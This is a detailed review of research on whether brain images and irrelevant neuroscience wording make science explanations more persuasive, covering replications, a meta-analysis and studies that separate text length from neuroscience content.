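Adding a brain picture to an article that already describes brain research seems to do little or nothing to make it more persuasive. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that such pictures made readers think better of the science, but ten replications of their strongest experiment found almost no effect. A few other studies did find an effect, in some cases when readers could compare a brain image with something plainer.

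### The three experiments of 2008

In the first experiment, 156 students at Colorado State University each read three invented news articles of about 300 words. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, a region at the side of the brain. This doesn't follow, because two activities can use the same region without either improving the other. The other articles, about meditation and video games, also contained reasoning errors, which gave students some reason to be sceptical.

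Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text only. McCabe and Castel found that students were most likely to agree that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image. The bar graph did not have this effect. The bar graph and the brain image improved ratings of the writing about equally (2.90 and 2.92 on the four-point scale, against 2.77 for text alone), and neither changed ratings of how well the title described the results.

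Brain images are also more visually complex than bar graphs, and complexity alone might impress readers. The second experiment therefore compared brain images with topographical maps, which show activity across the scalp in colour but don't look much like a brain. The 128 students again gave higher ratings to articles with a brain image, but the evidence was weak. The reported *t* of 1.85 corresponds to *p* = 0.067 in a two-sided test, and is significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that articles with maps might be rated higher.

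McCabe and Castel's third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", which contained no errors of reasoning. They gave it to 108 students, half of them with a brain image and half without, and asked whether brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. The image raised agreement by 0.26 points on the four-point scale (*d* = 0.40), a larger effect than in the earlier experiments (*d* = 0.26 and 0.20). The published statistics imply a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.51 points, so the true effect could have been negligible.

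### Did the images carry more information?

McCabe and Castel called their pictures "informationally equivalent", meaning that a reader could learn the same things from a brain image, a map or a graph. Hook and Farah, who report their own experiments on brain pictures in *Look Again* (2013), disputed this equivalence in a separate commentary. The bar graph for the television article showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe during each task. The brain image also showed where in the lobe the activity occurred, and the patches for television and arithmetic had similar shapes and positions. The article's argument depended on that similarity, so the image supported it better than the graph did. The scalp maps were also less specific than the brain images, because they represented recordings from widely spaced electrodes. Readers who preferred the brain images may have been responding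 to better evidence.

This is a good objection to the comparisons with graphs and maps, but it doesn't fully excuse the students. They were rating the reasoning, and although matching patches make it more believable that television and arithmetic use the same brain tissue, they don't do the same for the claim that television improves arithmetic.

The objection is weaker against the BBC experiment, which compared the image with no picture. The image showed frontal lobe activity and, according to Michael and colleagues, gave no information about whether the article's conclusions were accurate. The largest of the three effects therefore needs another explanation, and chance is an obvious candidate.

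### Ten attempts to repeat the BBC experiment

Michael and colleagues had hoped to build on the picture effect, but they couldn't obtain it, so they began trying to replicate it. They chose the BBC experiment because it had produced the largest effect. They told participants that the study was about visual and verbal learning styles, gave them the article with or without the brain image, and asked the original question about lie detection.

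In the original experiment, half the students read a version of the article in which a researcher criticised the use of brain scans to detect criminals. McCabe and Castel found no sign that the criticism mattered, so Michael and colleagues left it out of their first five experiments. When they then examined the original raw data, they found that the image apparently had a larger effect when the article included the criticism (*d* = 0.56) than when it didn't (*d* = 0.31). This is the opposite of what one would expect if criticism makes readers more careful. They added the criticism to their next five experiments in case the effect depended on it.

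| Experiment | Participants | People | Effect of image | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical Turk | 197 | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| 2 | Undergraduates | 75 | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.48 |
| 3 | High school students | 45 | 0.11 | −0.16 to 0.39 |
| 4 | Mechanical Turk | 368 | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.07 |
| 5 | Psychology undergraduates | 529 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| 6, with criticism | Mechanical Turk | 113 | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.41 |
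| 7, with criticism | General public | 68 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| 8, with criticism | Mechanical Turk | 191 | −0.06 | −0.25 to 0.14 |
| 9, with criticism | Mechanical Turk | 194 | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.37 |
| 10, with criticism | Mechanical Turk | 191 | −0.02 | −0.21 to 0.17 |

The ten experiments included 1,971 people. Combined with the original data, they gave an effect of 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. An image would have that effect if it raised the ratings of seven readers in a hundred by one point and didn't change the others. The original estimate was equivalent to a one-point increase for 26 readers in a hundred.

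The pooled figure includes the original result, which pulls it upwards. The ten new experiments alone average about 0.04 points, with an interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.11. Only the seventh was statistically significant on its own, and it was one of the smallest.

The larger effects came mostly from the smaller experiments, as would tend to happen by chance alone. Michael and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the effect truly varied between experiments, although the image seemed more persuasive on paper than online. The effect also did not depend on the reader's age or education.

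All ten experiments used the same article and the same question. They measure very well how one picture affects readers' judgment of one conclusion, but other pictures and texts could have different effects.

### Null results with other articles

In *Persuasive images in popular science*, Gruber and Dickerson (2012) gave 183 undergraduates a different news article. Each student saw it with an fMRI image, an artistic picture of a brain, a science-fiction image or no image. The four groups' evaluations did not differ significantly. But with only about 46 students per group, the study had roughly an even chance of missing an effect as large as the one in the BBC experiment.

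Hook and Farah had much more data, from 988 people in three online experiments. Critics such as Paul Bloom had complained that brain images attract public attention and research money, so Hook and Farah also asked people how interesting the research was and whether it deserved taxpayer funding.

Their first experiment gave the critics some support. In it, 180 participants read short descriptions of invented studies accompanied by brain scans, photographs or bar charts. On a scale from 0 to 100, research with brain scans scored 78 for interest, while research with photographs or bar charts scored about 70. Participants also thought research with scans was more innovative and more worthy of funding than research with bar charts, but not reliably more than research with photographs. Ratings of the reasoning averaged 78 with scans, 72 with photographs and 75 with charts. These differences were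 not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to exclude an effect like the original one.

The advantages disappeared in the two larger experiments, which used real news stories about food cravings, bullying and people's response to babies. In the last one, with 614 people, average agreement with the conclusions on a five-point scale was 3.72 with brain scans, 3.74 with photographs and 3.67 with bar charts. The 95% interval for the advantage of scans over charts runs from about −0.07 to 0.17 points, so at best the advantage is small. Scans didn't make the research seem more interesting or more worthy of funding either.

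Hook and Farah also tested Bloom's explanation for the appeal of brain images. Many people are dualists, meaning they think the mind is separate from the body, and Bloom suggested that they find it surprising to see a brain at work during thought. If so, dualists should respond more strongly to the images, but they did not. In the two larger experiments, dualists agreed less with the articles' conclusions, whichever picture they saw.

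Hook and Farah had no condition without a picture, so photographs and brain scans could have increased persuasion equally. Their experiments are evidence against brain images being especially persuasive, but they can't show whether illustrations in general persuade. The experiments by Michael and colleagues partly address that question, because half of their participants saw no picture.

Neurorealism means treating a psychological phenomenon as real because a brain study shows activity linked to it. In a later study, *A reexamination of the neurorealism effect*, Popescu, Thompson and colleagues (2016) gave 112 students an article that praised or criticised fMRI, with or without a brain image. The article's slant affected students' agreement, but the image had no detectable effect, though this result is less informative than it looks.

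Popescu and colleagues argue that the image effect was so small that a bigger sample would not have made it significant. But the groups differed by 0.14 points, nearly a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study of about 570 people would usually detect that. It's also unclear which group agreed more, because they describe a scale from 1 for strong agreement to 7 for strong disagreement but treat higher scores as agreement when they discuss slant.

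### Why the belief lasted

By late 2012, *Seeing is believing* was receiving nearly 40 citations a year, and other authors often exaggerated its findings. For example, Michael and colleagues quote a claim in an education journal that brain images make "both educators and scientists" more likely to believe statements, although McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates.

*Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias* (Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2013) describes the neuroscience information in the experiments by Weisberg and colleagues as "including neuroimages", although those participants read text and saw no pictures. Errors like this made it look as though two teams had found that brain pictures persuade.

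Hook and Farah's commentary offered several reasons why the belief had survived. It suited psychologists who thought that brain imaging was taking money from behavioural research. It was also plausible, because the images are attractive and come from impressive machines, so people may have examined the evidence less carefully. And studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. They quoted Neuroskeptic's remark that the oldest and most dangerous allure is that of anything that confirms what people already believe. These were sensible guesses, but nobody had tested them.

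Some publications repeated the original claim even after the replications. *Decision making with visualizations*, a 2018 review, states as fact that readers see better scientific reasoning in articles with brain images, and cites McCabe and Castel. Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, however, uses the experiment in an introductory psychology lesson on findings that failed to replicate.

### Studies in which pictures mattered

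Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013) ran five experiments in *Fooled By the Brain*. The first four, a mixture of direct and conceptual replications, found no effect of brain images. In the fifth, participants read two invented research summaries, both with faulty reasoning. When only one summary had a high-quality three-dimensional brain image, participants rated its reasoning more highly than the other's.

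Schweitzer concluded, in ASU News' *Researchers show brain neuroimages have lost 'wow factor'*, that brain images aren't particularly persuasive "unless you have something to compare them to". That is a reasonable reading, but the fifth experiment differed from a normal news article in other ways. According to Popescu and colleagues, the summaries had weak arguments and no neuroscience wording, and Schweitzer's team chose these conditions because they seemed likely to produce an effect. A single success after four failures also needs to be replicated before it counts as strong evidence.

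Schweitzer and colleagues also suggested that their replications failed because the public had grown used to brain images since 2008. This could be true even though the text effect persisted, because people could tire of the pictures and still find the words persuasive. But McCabe and Castel had already suggested that their own effects were not larger because the students in their study had seen plenty of brain images before. The original estimates were imprecise enough that the later results could differ from them without any change in the public.

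Riquel Hafdahl, a student of Schweitzer's, tested the comparison account with mock trials in *Opposing Experts, Relative Judgments, and the Reemergence of the Neuroimage Bias* (2016). In the first study, 408 people read about a man who had attacked his neighbour. In some versions, opposing experts disagreed about whether the man's frontal lobes worked normally, and one had a brain image while the other had a graph. Participants were more punitive when the prosecution had the image and less punitive when the defence had it, as the comparison account predicts.

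The second study, with 240 people and a civil claim about chronic pain, did not follow the same pattern. Participants were more likely to favour the plaintiff when either side presented a brain image, even when the defence used it to dispute the pain. Any picture of the plaintiff's brain may have made the pain seem more real. This would be neurorealism, and it would not depend on which expert's exhibit looked better.

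Most earlier research on mock jurors found that brain pictures had little effect. Hook and Farah conclude from this research that neuroscience testimony can influence jurors but that pictures add little to it. Baker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 73 students reading about a similar assault, with either a brain scan or a bar graph as evidence of damage. The scan did not change verdicts or recommended punishment, and it drew fewer looks than the graph, mainly because students spent longer on the graph's caption.

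The scan did raise readers' estimate of how likely the man was to offend again, from 5.44 to 6.24 on a seven-point scale. This may be because the scan gave them more information than the graph did, which was also a problem in the 2008 experiments. The scan showed a large dark area in the man's brain, while the graph showed only lower activity. Visible damage looks permanent, so a reader could sensibly expect the behaviour to continue.

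Ikeda, Kitagami and colleagues (2013), in *Neuroscientific information bias in metacomprehension*, tested whether brain images affect how well readers think they understand a text. Participants read a text about brain imaging findings, rated their understanding of it and then took a comprehension test. Those who saw brain images thought they had understood more than those who saw only text, but scored no better. A second experiment found the same pattern when the comparison group saw a bar graph instead, and participants who saw brain images also found the text more credible. Brain images could therefore affect readers without changing their agreement with a conclusion, because readers who feel they understand a text have less reason to reread it.

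Im and colleagues (2017) reported an effect when articles contained both neuroscience text and a brain image. That result doesn't separate the picture's contribution from the text's, and the versions with neuroscience were also longer.

The type of image may also matter. *Different clues from different views* (Keehner, Mayberry and Fischer, 2011) compared five kinds of brain image and found that three-dimensional ones made articles seem more scientific. Hook and Farah point out that three-dimensionality was the only one of four image features to have an effect, and that the effect was significant only without a correction for multiple tests. The study also had no version without an image, so it shows at most that some brain images make articles seem more scientific than others do. Schweitzer and colleagues used a three-dimensional image from this study in their successful fifth experiment.

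### When does a picture add something?

Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain picture has little effect when the text has already persuaded readers, as it may have in the BBC article, which was about brain scans from its title onwards.

An experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues fits this suggestion. They gave 91 students explanations of psychological findings in three forms: without neuroscience, with an irrelevant sentence about the brain, and with both that sentence and a brain image. The sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. The image added another 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.27.

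These students each read all three forms, so being able to compare evidently isn't enough to make a picture persuasive. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues where an image did persuade, participants could also compare, but the text had no brain wording. Perhaps the image worked there because it was the only sign of neuroscience.

But Fernandez-Duque and colleagues did not test an image without a brain sentence, so their results would look the same if pictures simply had no effect. A better test would give some readers the sentence, some the image, some both and some neither. If the suggestion by Michael and colleagues is right, the image should help only, or mainly, when the sentence is missing. Their suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the results of Ikeda and colleagues, whose readers responded to brain images even though the text was already about neuroscience.

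Michael and colleagues offer a second explanation, which is that a picture helps readers understand something when they can connect it to things they know, as they can with a diagram of a bicycle pump. Someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are may get no more from a brain scan than from an ink blot. If this is right, a brain picture should help readers who know something about the brain more than those who don't. The replications found no difference by education, but that is only weak evidence against the explanation, since most educated people have never studied neuroscience.

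The reader's motivation could matter too. Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* criticises the picture studies for ignoring established theories of persuasion. These theories imply that an image's influence depends on whether it is central to the message and whether the audience is willing and able to think the message through. For example, a brain scan might make a weak argument more persuasive to a distracted reader but not to an attentive one.

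Popescu and colleagues note that ordinary readers almost never see two versions of an article side by side. They usually see a brain picture in a story that is already about the brain, much as participants did in the ten replications. Schweitzer points out that trials are different because jurors have to weigh evidence from competing experts.

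## How large is the effect when all the studies are pooled?

Across 60 experiments, adding neuroscience raised lay readers' ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. This figure is a weighted average from Bennett and McLaughlin's (2023) meta-analysis, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*. It covers both text and pictures, and results differed widely between experiments. Irrelevant neuroscience seems to make readers more satisfied and more confident that they understand, but hardly more likely to agree.

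### Which experiments went in

Bennett and McLaughlin searched four databases of psychology and medicine in September 2021 and again in December 2022. In the second search, the phrase "seductive allure" returned 436 records, and a broader query about brain images and legal judgment returned 4,095. Nearly all were irrelevant, usually because they reported neuroscience rather than people's reactions to it. The searches left 35 papers to assess. Bennett and McLaughlin found 13 more studies through reference lists and added an unpublished study of their own.

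The meta-analysis included only experiments that compared neuroscience text, brain images or both with similar material that lacked them. Participants had to be laypeople, meaning people without an undergraduate degree in a relevant field, which ruled out the experts from the 2008 text study. The meta-analysis left out seven more studies because their authors did not reply to requests for missing data or could not supply it.

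Leaving out those seven studies could affect the average. Researchers often report a non-significant result in a few words, without means or standard deviations, so null results may be overrepresented among the seven. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence and a handbook on conducting them, advises reviewers to keep such studies in the review and discuss how their absence from the average might affect it.

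The final pool had 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations. (Väth and colleagues give the number as 13,800, apparently a slip.)

### How the average works

For each experiment, the meta-analysts took the difference between ratings of explanations with and without neuroscience and converted it to Hedges' *g*. Where an experiment used both good and circular explanations, they averaged over the two, so their result can't show whether neuroscience helps circular explanations more than good ones. If it does, the pooled figure understates the effect on circular explanations and overstates the effect on good ones.

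They then combined the experiments with a random-effects model. This model assumes that the true effect differs from one experiment to another, which is sensible here because the materials and questions differ so much. Each experiment receives this weight:

weight = 1 / (*SE*² + *τ*²)

*SE* is the standard error, which measures how imprecise one experiment's estimate is, and *τ* (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects. The published results imply a *τ* of about 0.23. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups has an *SE*² of about 0.10, and one with 200 in each has about 0.01. The larger experiment would count ten times as much as the smaller one if *τ* were zero, but it counts only about 2.4 times as much when *τ* is 0.23. As Cochrane points out, this pulls the average towards the results of small studies, which is a problem if small studies exaggerate the effect.

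Bennett and McLaughlin ran the analysis with and without eight outliers:

| | Experiments | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 60 | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.31 | −0.22 to 0.72 | 87.2% |
| Without outliers | 52 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 43.5% |

### How big is 0.25?

If we pick one random reader of the version with neuroscience and one of the version without it, the first will give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience made no difference. Wuensch (2015) explains the calculation in *CL*, a statistics handout. We divide the effect size, 0.25, by √2 to get 0.177, then look up the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that value. For comparison, a randomly chosen young American man is taller than a randomly chosen young woman about 92% of the time.

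The calculation assumes that ratings are continuous and normally distributed. On a seven-point scale, many pairs of readers would give the same rating, and the 57% includes roughly half of these ties. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, the effect is about a third of a point.

### Why the range matters as much as the average

The confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.31 concerns only the average and doesn't show how much the effect varies. The prediction interval does, because it gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall. The handbook by Cochrane gives this formula, where *M* is the average and *t* is close to 2 for 60 experiments:

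*M* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + *SE*²)

Here *SE* is the standard error of the average, about 0.03, and it adds almost nothing to the width of the interval. Nearly all of the width comes from differences between experiments. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about one in seven is below zero and another one in seven is above 0.5. A new experiment could find a medium effect, no effect or a small reversal without contradicting the meta-analysis. The *I*² of 87% means that most of the variation in the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

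The eight outliers were experiments whose confidence intervals did not overlap with that of the average effect. In three of them, readers gave slightly higher ratings to explanations without neuroscience. The other five had effects between 0.61 and 1.14. Leaving out all eight cuts *τ* from about 0.23 to 0.10 and raises the lower end of the prediction interval to zero.

The narrower interval probably understates the uncertainty. Removing the results that differ most from the average makes the remaining ones look consistent, whatever the reason for the difference. Bennett and McLaughlin acknowledge that they had no prior reason to drop these experiments. Some of the strongest effects in the pool came from the explanations that Weisberg's team wrote for the 2008 study, so the analysis without outliers excludes some of the best evidence for the original claim.

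### What made the effect larger?

To find out why the results differed, the pair divided the 52 remaining experiments into groups. Adding the outliers back made the effects larger and more variable but did not change the overall pattern.

| Comparison | Result | Planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Within-subjects or between-subjects design | 0.28 and 0.18 | Yes |
| Text or brain images | Text stronger | Yes |
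| Satisfaction and felt understanding, or agreement and conviction | 0.28 and 0.09 | No, found afterwards |

The difference between designs was statistically significant (*p* = 0.012), possibly because participants who see both versions can compare them. In the experiment where Schweitzer's team did find an effect of brain images, the image raised ratings by half a standard deviation among participants who had already seen a version without it, but had no effect on those who saw it first. Readers rarely make such comparisons in ordinary reading, so the between-subjects figure of 0.18 is the better guide to the effect there.

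Part of this difference could also come from how researchers calculate effect sizes. In a within-subjects design, they can divide the mean change in rating by the standard deviation of the changes, which is often smaller than the standard deviation of the ratings themselves. Wuensch warns that this exaggerates the effect. If some of the pooled studies used that method, the true advantage of within-subjects designs is smaller than it looks.

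The comparison of text and images is consistent with the replications. The pair had also predicted that combining text and images would have a larger effect than text alone, but it did not. The average effect of the combination was about the same as for images alone, and its results varied much more.

The meta-analysis also tested whether the effect has faded as the public has become used to neuroscience. The estimated decline was 0.011 standard deviations per year, which was not statistically significant and which Bennett and McLaughlin treat as minor. But over 15 years it would add up to about 0.17 standard deviations, or two-thirds of the average effect. The 95% interval runs from a decline of 0.035 per year to a rise of 0.013, so the data are consistent with a steep fall, no change or a modest increase.

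### Satisfied but not convinced

The most interesting result is that neuroscience had a larger effect on readers' satisfaction than on whether they were convinced, although the pair noticed this only after looking at the data. They put the within-subjects experiments in one group and sorted the rest by what researchers had asked. Experiments on satisfaction, quality or felt understanding had an average effect of 0.28, while those that asked whether readers agreed with the material or found it convincing averaged 0.09. Courtroom experiments gave mixed results, perhaps because evidence of brain damage can make a defendant seem both less blameworthy and more dangerous.

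If one reader who saw the neuroscience and one who didn't are picked at random, the first will give the higher rating about 58% of the time for an effect of 0.28, and just under 53% of the time for an effect of 0.09. Bennett and McLaughlin suggest that irrelevant neuroscience affects how readers feel about an explanation more than whether they judge a claim to be true. For example, a reader may find an article on lie detection more satisfying because it mentions brain scans, but still doubt that the scans can catch liars.

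However, the two groups of experiments differed in their use of pictures and text as well as in the question. Of the 18 experiments on conviction, 11 were the original BBC experiment and the ten replications by Michael and colleagues, all of which tested a picture. Those 11 had an average standardised effect of 0.13, while the other seven ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. The figure of 0.09 is therefore mainly evidence about pictures, while much of the evidence on satisfaction comes from text. Cochrane calls such characteristics confounded, because a comparison between groups of studies can't separate their influences.

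Studies that measure several outcomes help here because they use the same kind of material for every question. Rhodes, Shah and a co-author did this with mock news articles. Adding neuroscience raised readers' sense of understanding by 0.94 standard deviations and ratings of quality modestly, but it did not make the articles more convincing or affect whether readers spotted a flaw in the research. This matches what Ikeda's team found with pictures. These results suggest that the effect depends on the outcome measured, whether the neuroscience comes as words or images. Bennett and McLaughlin also stress in their summary for the journal's blog that neuroscience gives laypeople a sense of understanding without any objective gain.

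The size of the gap is less certain, partly because the boundary between questions about conviction and questions about quality is blurry. The pair counted one of McCabe and Castel's questions, whether the scientific reasoning made sense, as a measure of conviction, but it could equally measure quality. They also drew this boundary after seeing the results, which makes a large gap more likely to arise by chance.

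The instructions may also have contributed. Some satisfaction experiments, like the 2008 text study, presented the findings as solid, so readers did not need convincing that they were true. The pair suggest that neuroscience may be most appealing in that situation.

### Are null results missing?

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. It affects small studies most, because they usually need a large effect to reach statistical significance. Analysts often look for it with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect size against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel.

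The lower left of this funnel was nearly empty because few small experiments had found no effect or a negative one, while a handful of experiments had effects above 0.80. The abstract of the preprint, *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, reports "evidence of publication bias". The journal article discusses the problem but doesn't mention it in the abstract.

Bennett and McLaughlin had not expected publication bias, because journals had published several prominent null results. But three of four unpublished studies reported no significant effect, which also suggested that the published average was too high. One was their own, with a *g* of 0.04, and the other two were dissertations, one of which included PhD students who would count as experts. The fourth study, also a dissertation, found that brain-based diagnoses affected recommended prison sentences. Bennett and McLaughlin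 accept that the true average may be lower than 0.25.

They also report a Rosenthal's fail-safe number of 5,270, an estimate of how many unpublished null results it would take to make the average effect non-significant. It is implausible that so many unpublished experiments on this topic exist, so the effect looks secure.

This number is much weaker evidence than it appears, because it is calculated by assuming that the hidden studies have an average effect of zero. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 2000) points out that unpublished studies are a biased sample by definition. If there is no real effect and journals publish the studies whose results chance has pushed upwards, the remaining studies will average below zero, and far fewer of them will be needed to cancel out the published ones.

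*A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research* (Heene, 2010) traces this objection to 1978. Two researchers had calculated that it would take 65,000 hidden studies to cancel the 345 in their review. A critic replied that 345 would be enough if the hidden studies had negative results. Heene adds that if the 345 were the luckiest 5% of all studies, the total would be only 6,900. By the same reasoning, the 60 neuroscience experiments would imply 1,140 hidden ones, about a fifth of the fail-safe number.

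Even 1,140 hidden experiments would be implausible for such a narrow topic. Many of the 60 experiments also found nothing significant, so they can't be just the 5% that reached significance by chance. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to have created the whole effect, but it could easily have inflated it. If there were 60 unpublished experiments of similar precision with an average effect of zero, including them would halve the estimate to about 0.13. The fail-safe number doesn't address this possibility because it concerns statistical significance, not effect size. The 2017 edition of the Cochrane Handbook advises against using it, partly for this reason.

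Bennett and McLaughlin's better reply is that the lopsided funnel may reflect different kinds of effect. Eleven studies had a standard error above 0.20, which in a between-subjects design means fewer than about 100 people. Seven of these measured quality or satisfaction. If neuroscience affects satisfaction more than agreement, these small studies would have larger effects even if no study were missing. The same edition by Cochrane also treats publication bias as only one possible cause of a lopsided funnel.

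The pair urge caution about this explanation because they thought of it after seeing the data. If many satisfaction studies are small, publication bias would have inflated their average more than the average for conviction, so some of the gap between the two averages could be an artefact.

Five text experiments by Michael and colleagues, who reported every result, found an average rise of about a third of a standard deviation. This is close to the pooled figure of 0.28, so publication bias probably doesn't account for most of the effect on satisfaction, at least when the explanation is bad.

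### The choices behind the numbers

The pair did not preregister their review. As *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) notes, a meta-analysis requires many decisions, such as which studies to include. Without a registered plan, readers have to rely on the authors' account of which decisions they made before seeing the results. The pair do say which analyses they had not planned.

The planned comparisons also depended partly on the data. The pair expected stronger effects in within-subjects designs because Schweitzer's team had reported one, and stronger effects of text partly because of the replications by Michael and colleagues. Both sets of experiments were in the pool, so the meta-analysis partly tested these ideas on the studies that had suggested them. Cochrane acknowledges that this is hard to avoid, since reviewers often know some of the results when they write their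 plan.

When an experiment had more than two conditions, the meta-analysis used the "strongest" version of each, meaning the one with the richest material, not the largest result. For example, it used text with an image over text alone, and a psychological explanation over no explanation. A richer neuroscience condition tends to increase the estimated effect, while a better comparison text tends to reduce it.

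The choice of condition mattered more in some experiments than in others. In the one by Fernandez-Duque's team, adding an image to the brain sentence barely changed ratings, so either choice would have given a similar result. Im's team, however, found that text and an image together improved ratings but neither did so alone. Using the combined condition made that study count as support for the effect rather than as the null result that text alone would have given.

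The 60 experiments were also not fully independent. Eleven used the same BBC article, and several others used the same 18 items from the 2008 text study, so a peculiarity of one article or item can affect many results. An analysis that treats each experiment as independent overstates the precision of the average, so the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than 0.18 to 0.31.

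## Is it the neuroscience, or only longer and more scientific wording?

In 2009 Neuroskeptic objected that the 2008 text study had not shown that neuroscience in particular makes explanations more appealing, because the versions with neuroscience were also longer, contained more jargon, and seemed to offer two explanations instead of one. Later experiments partly supported the objection. Readers do prefer longer explanations, but mentioning the brain raises ratings even when both versions are the same length, and plain wording about the brain raises them about as much as technical wording.

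Neuroskeptic suggested adding a "double psychology" condition, in which people would read explanations padded with extra psychological content or terminology. If the padding raised ratings as much as the brain sentence did, the effect would have little to do with neuroscience.

### Separating length from neuroscience

In 2015 Weisberg and colleagues ran an experiment that included such a control. They lengthened the explanations without neuroscience by adding superfluous psychological wording. They also shortened the explanations with neuroscience to match the original plain ones, because they worried that padding alone might seem out of place and lower the ratings it was meant to equalise. Each participant saw only long or only short explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without. (The abstract counts 322 people and the method section 381.)

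These were the average ratings on the scale from −3 to +3:

| Comparison | Lower average | Higher average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long explanations | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Without and with neuroscience | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Circular and good explanations | −0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The best-fitting statistical model had no interaction between length and neuroscience, so their effects add up. A long explanation with neuroscience should therefore score about 0.45 points higher than a short one without it. The 2008 study made that comparison and found an average rise of 0.47 points among its novices. If the new figures apply to the old materials, length accounts for about half of the original average effect.

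The effect of length is small, at 0.23 points, or about an eighth of a standard deviation in this experiment, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.44 points. Women rated long explanations 0.41 points higher than short ones, while men rated the two about equally, and the team had no explanation for this difference.

The best-fitting model had no interaction between neuroscience and explanation quality either. Neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, so this experiment doesn't support the team's claim that neuroscience interferes with people's ability to tell them apart.

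### Choosing between two explanations

The team's second experiment tested more directly whether people could tell good explanations from circular ones. Participants (255 according to the abstract, 260 according to the method section) saw a good and a circular explanation of the same finding side by side and chose the more satisfying one or said the two were equal. All the explanations were short, so length couldn't favour those with neuroscience.

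When neither explanation mentioned the brain, people chose the good one on 63.5% of trials, so they made many mistakes even without neuroscience. They did worst when only the circular explanation mentioned the brain, choosing the good one on 51.7% of trials. Guessing would have given 33%. These percentages count "both are equal" as a wrong answer, so the drop doesn't show how many people preferred the circular explanation.

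The fall came mainly from undergraduates. Their odds of choosing the good explanation were about three times as high when neither explanation included neuroscience as when only the circular one did. Among Mechanical Turk workers, the difference between these two conditions was not statistically significant.

People chose correctly most often, 72.0% of the time, when both explanations contained neuroscience. This counts against the idea that sentences about the brain hide circularity, since hidden flaws should make the choice harder. Perhaps readers count a mention of the brain in an explanation's favour, so neither explanation gains an advantage when both have one.

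Participants' written reasons fit this reading. In the two conditions with neuroscience, 58% of the reasons contained a brain-related word, and in 84% of those the participant treated the brain information as a merit. One person found an explanation more factual because it was "talking about brain parts and stuff". Others saw the problem, including a Mechanical Turk worker who dismissed the frontal lobe sentence as "mumbo jumbo".

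### Do readers need the jargon?

For a third experiment, Weisberg and colleagues wrote two versions of the neuroscience text. One used generic phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and the other used as many technical terms as possible, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Explanations with either version had an average rating of about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience.

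The team concluded that any reference to the brain is enough. The third experiment only partly supports this, because its ratings without neuroscience came from participants in the first experiment. Those participants had not been asked to justify their ratings or pass an attention check, whereas the third experiment excluded 50 people who failed one. The groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read.

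The comparison between plain and technical wording is sounder, since the team assigned those versions at random. But with 170 participants, its margin of error is at least 0.29 points, about as large as the apparent effect of neuroscience. Jargon is probably not the main cause of the effect, though it could still contribute to it.

### Three accounts of the brain's appeal

If length and jargon don't fully explain the effect, there must be something about the brain that appeals to readers. Researchers have proposed several accounts, three of which make different predictions:

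| Account | Why the brain appeals | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige of science | Neuroscience seems rigorous and expert | Irrelevant genetics, chemistry or mathematics should also improve explanations in psychology |
| The brain as "engine of the mind" | People believe that the brain produces thought and behaviour | Neuroscience should help more than other respected sciences |
| Implicit dualism | People sense that the mind is not physical, so they find it puzzling that a thought can move a body, and a cause in the brain removes the puzzle | The preference for brain information should be strongest for traits that seem least physical |

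Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested the first two accounts against each other. They ran four experiments with 385 students, always placing the superfluous sentence at the end of the explanation. The first experiment tested brain images and did not compare neuroscience with any other science. The second added sentences from social science, and the last two also used "hard" sciences, including genetics, biochemistry, physics and mathematics.

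For the curse of knowledge, the social science sentence linked self-knowledge to growing up in an interdependent society, and the hard science sentence linked it to changes in the structure of DNA.

The next table gives the differences on a seven-point scale, with intervals calculated from the published test statistics. The team reported effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in ratings associated with a comparison after excluding variation from other sources, such as some raters being more generous than others. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

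| Experiment | Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (91 students) | Neuroscience over no addition | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.11 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Neuroscience with image over neuroscience alone | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 2 (90 students) | Neuroscience over no addition | 0.48 | 0.22 to 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 2 | Neuroscience over social science | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.52 | 0.08 |
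| 2 | Social science over no addition | 0.18 | −0.05 to 0.41 | 0.03 |
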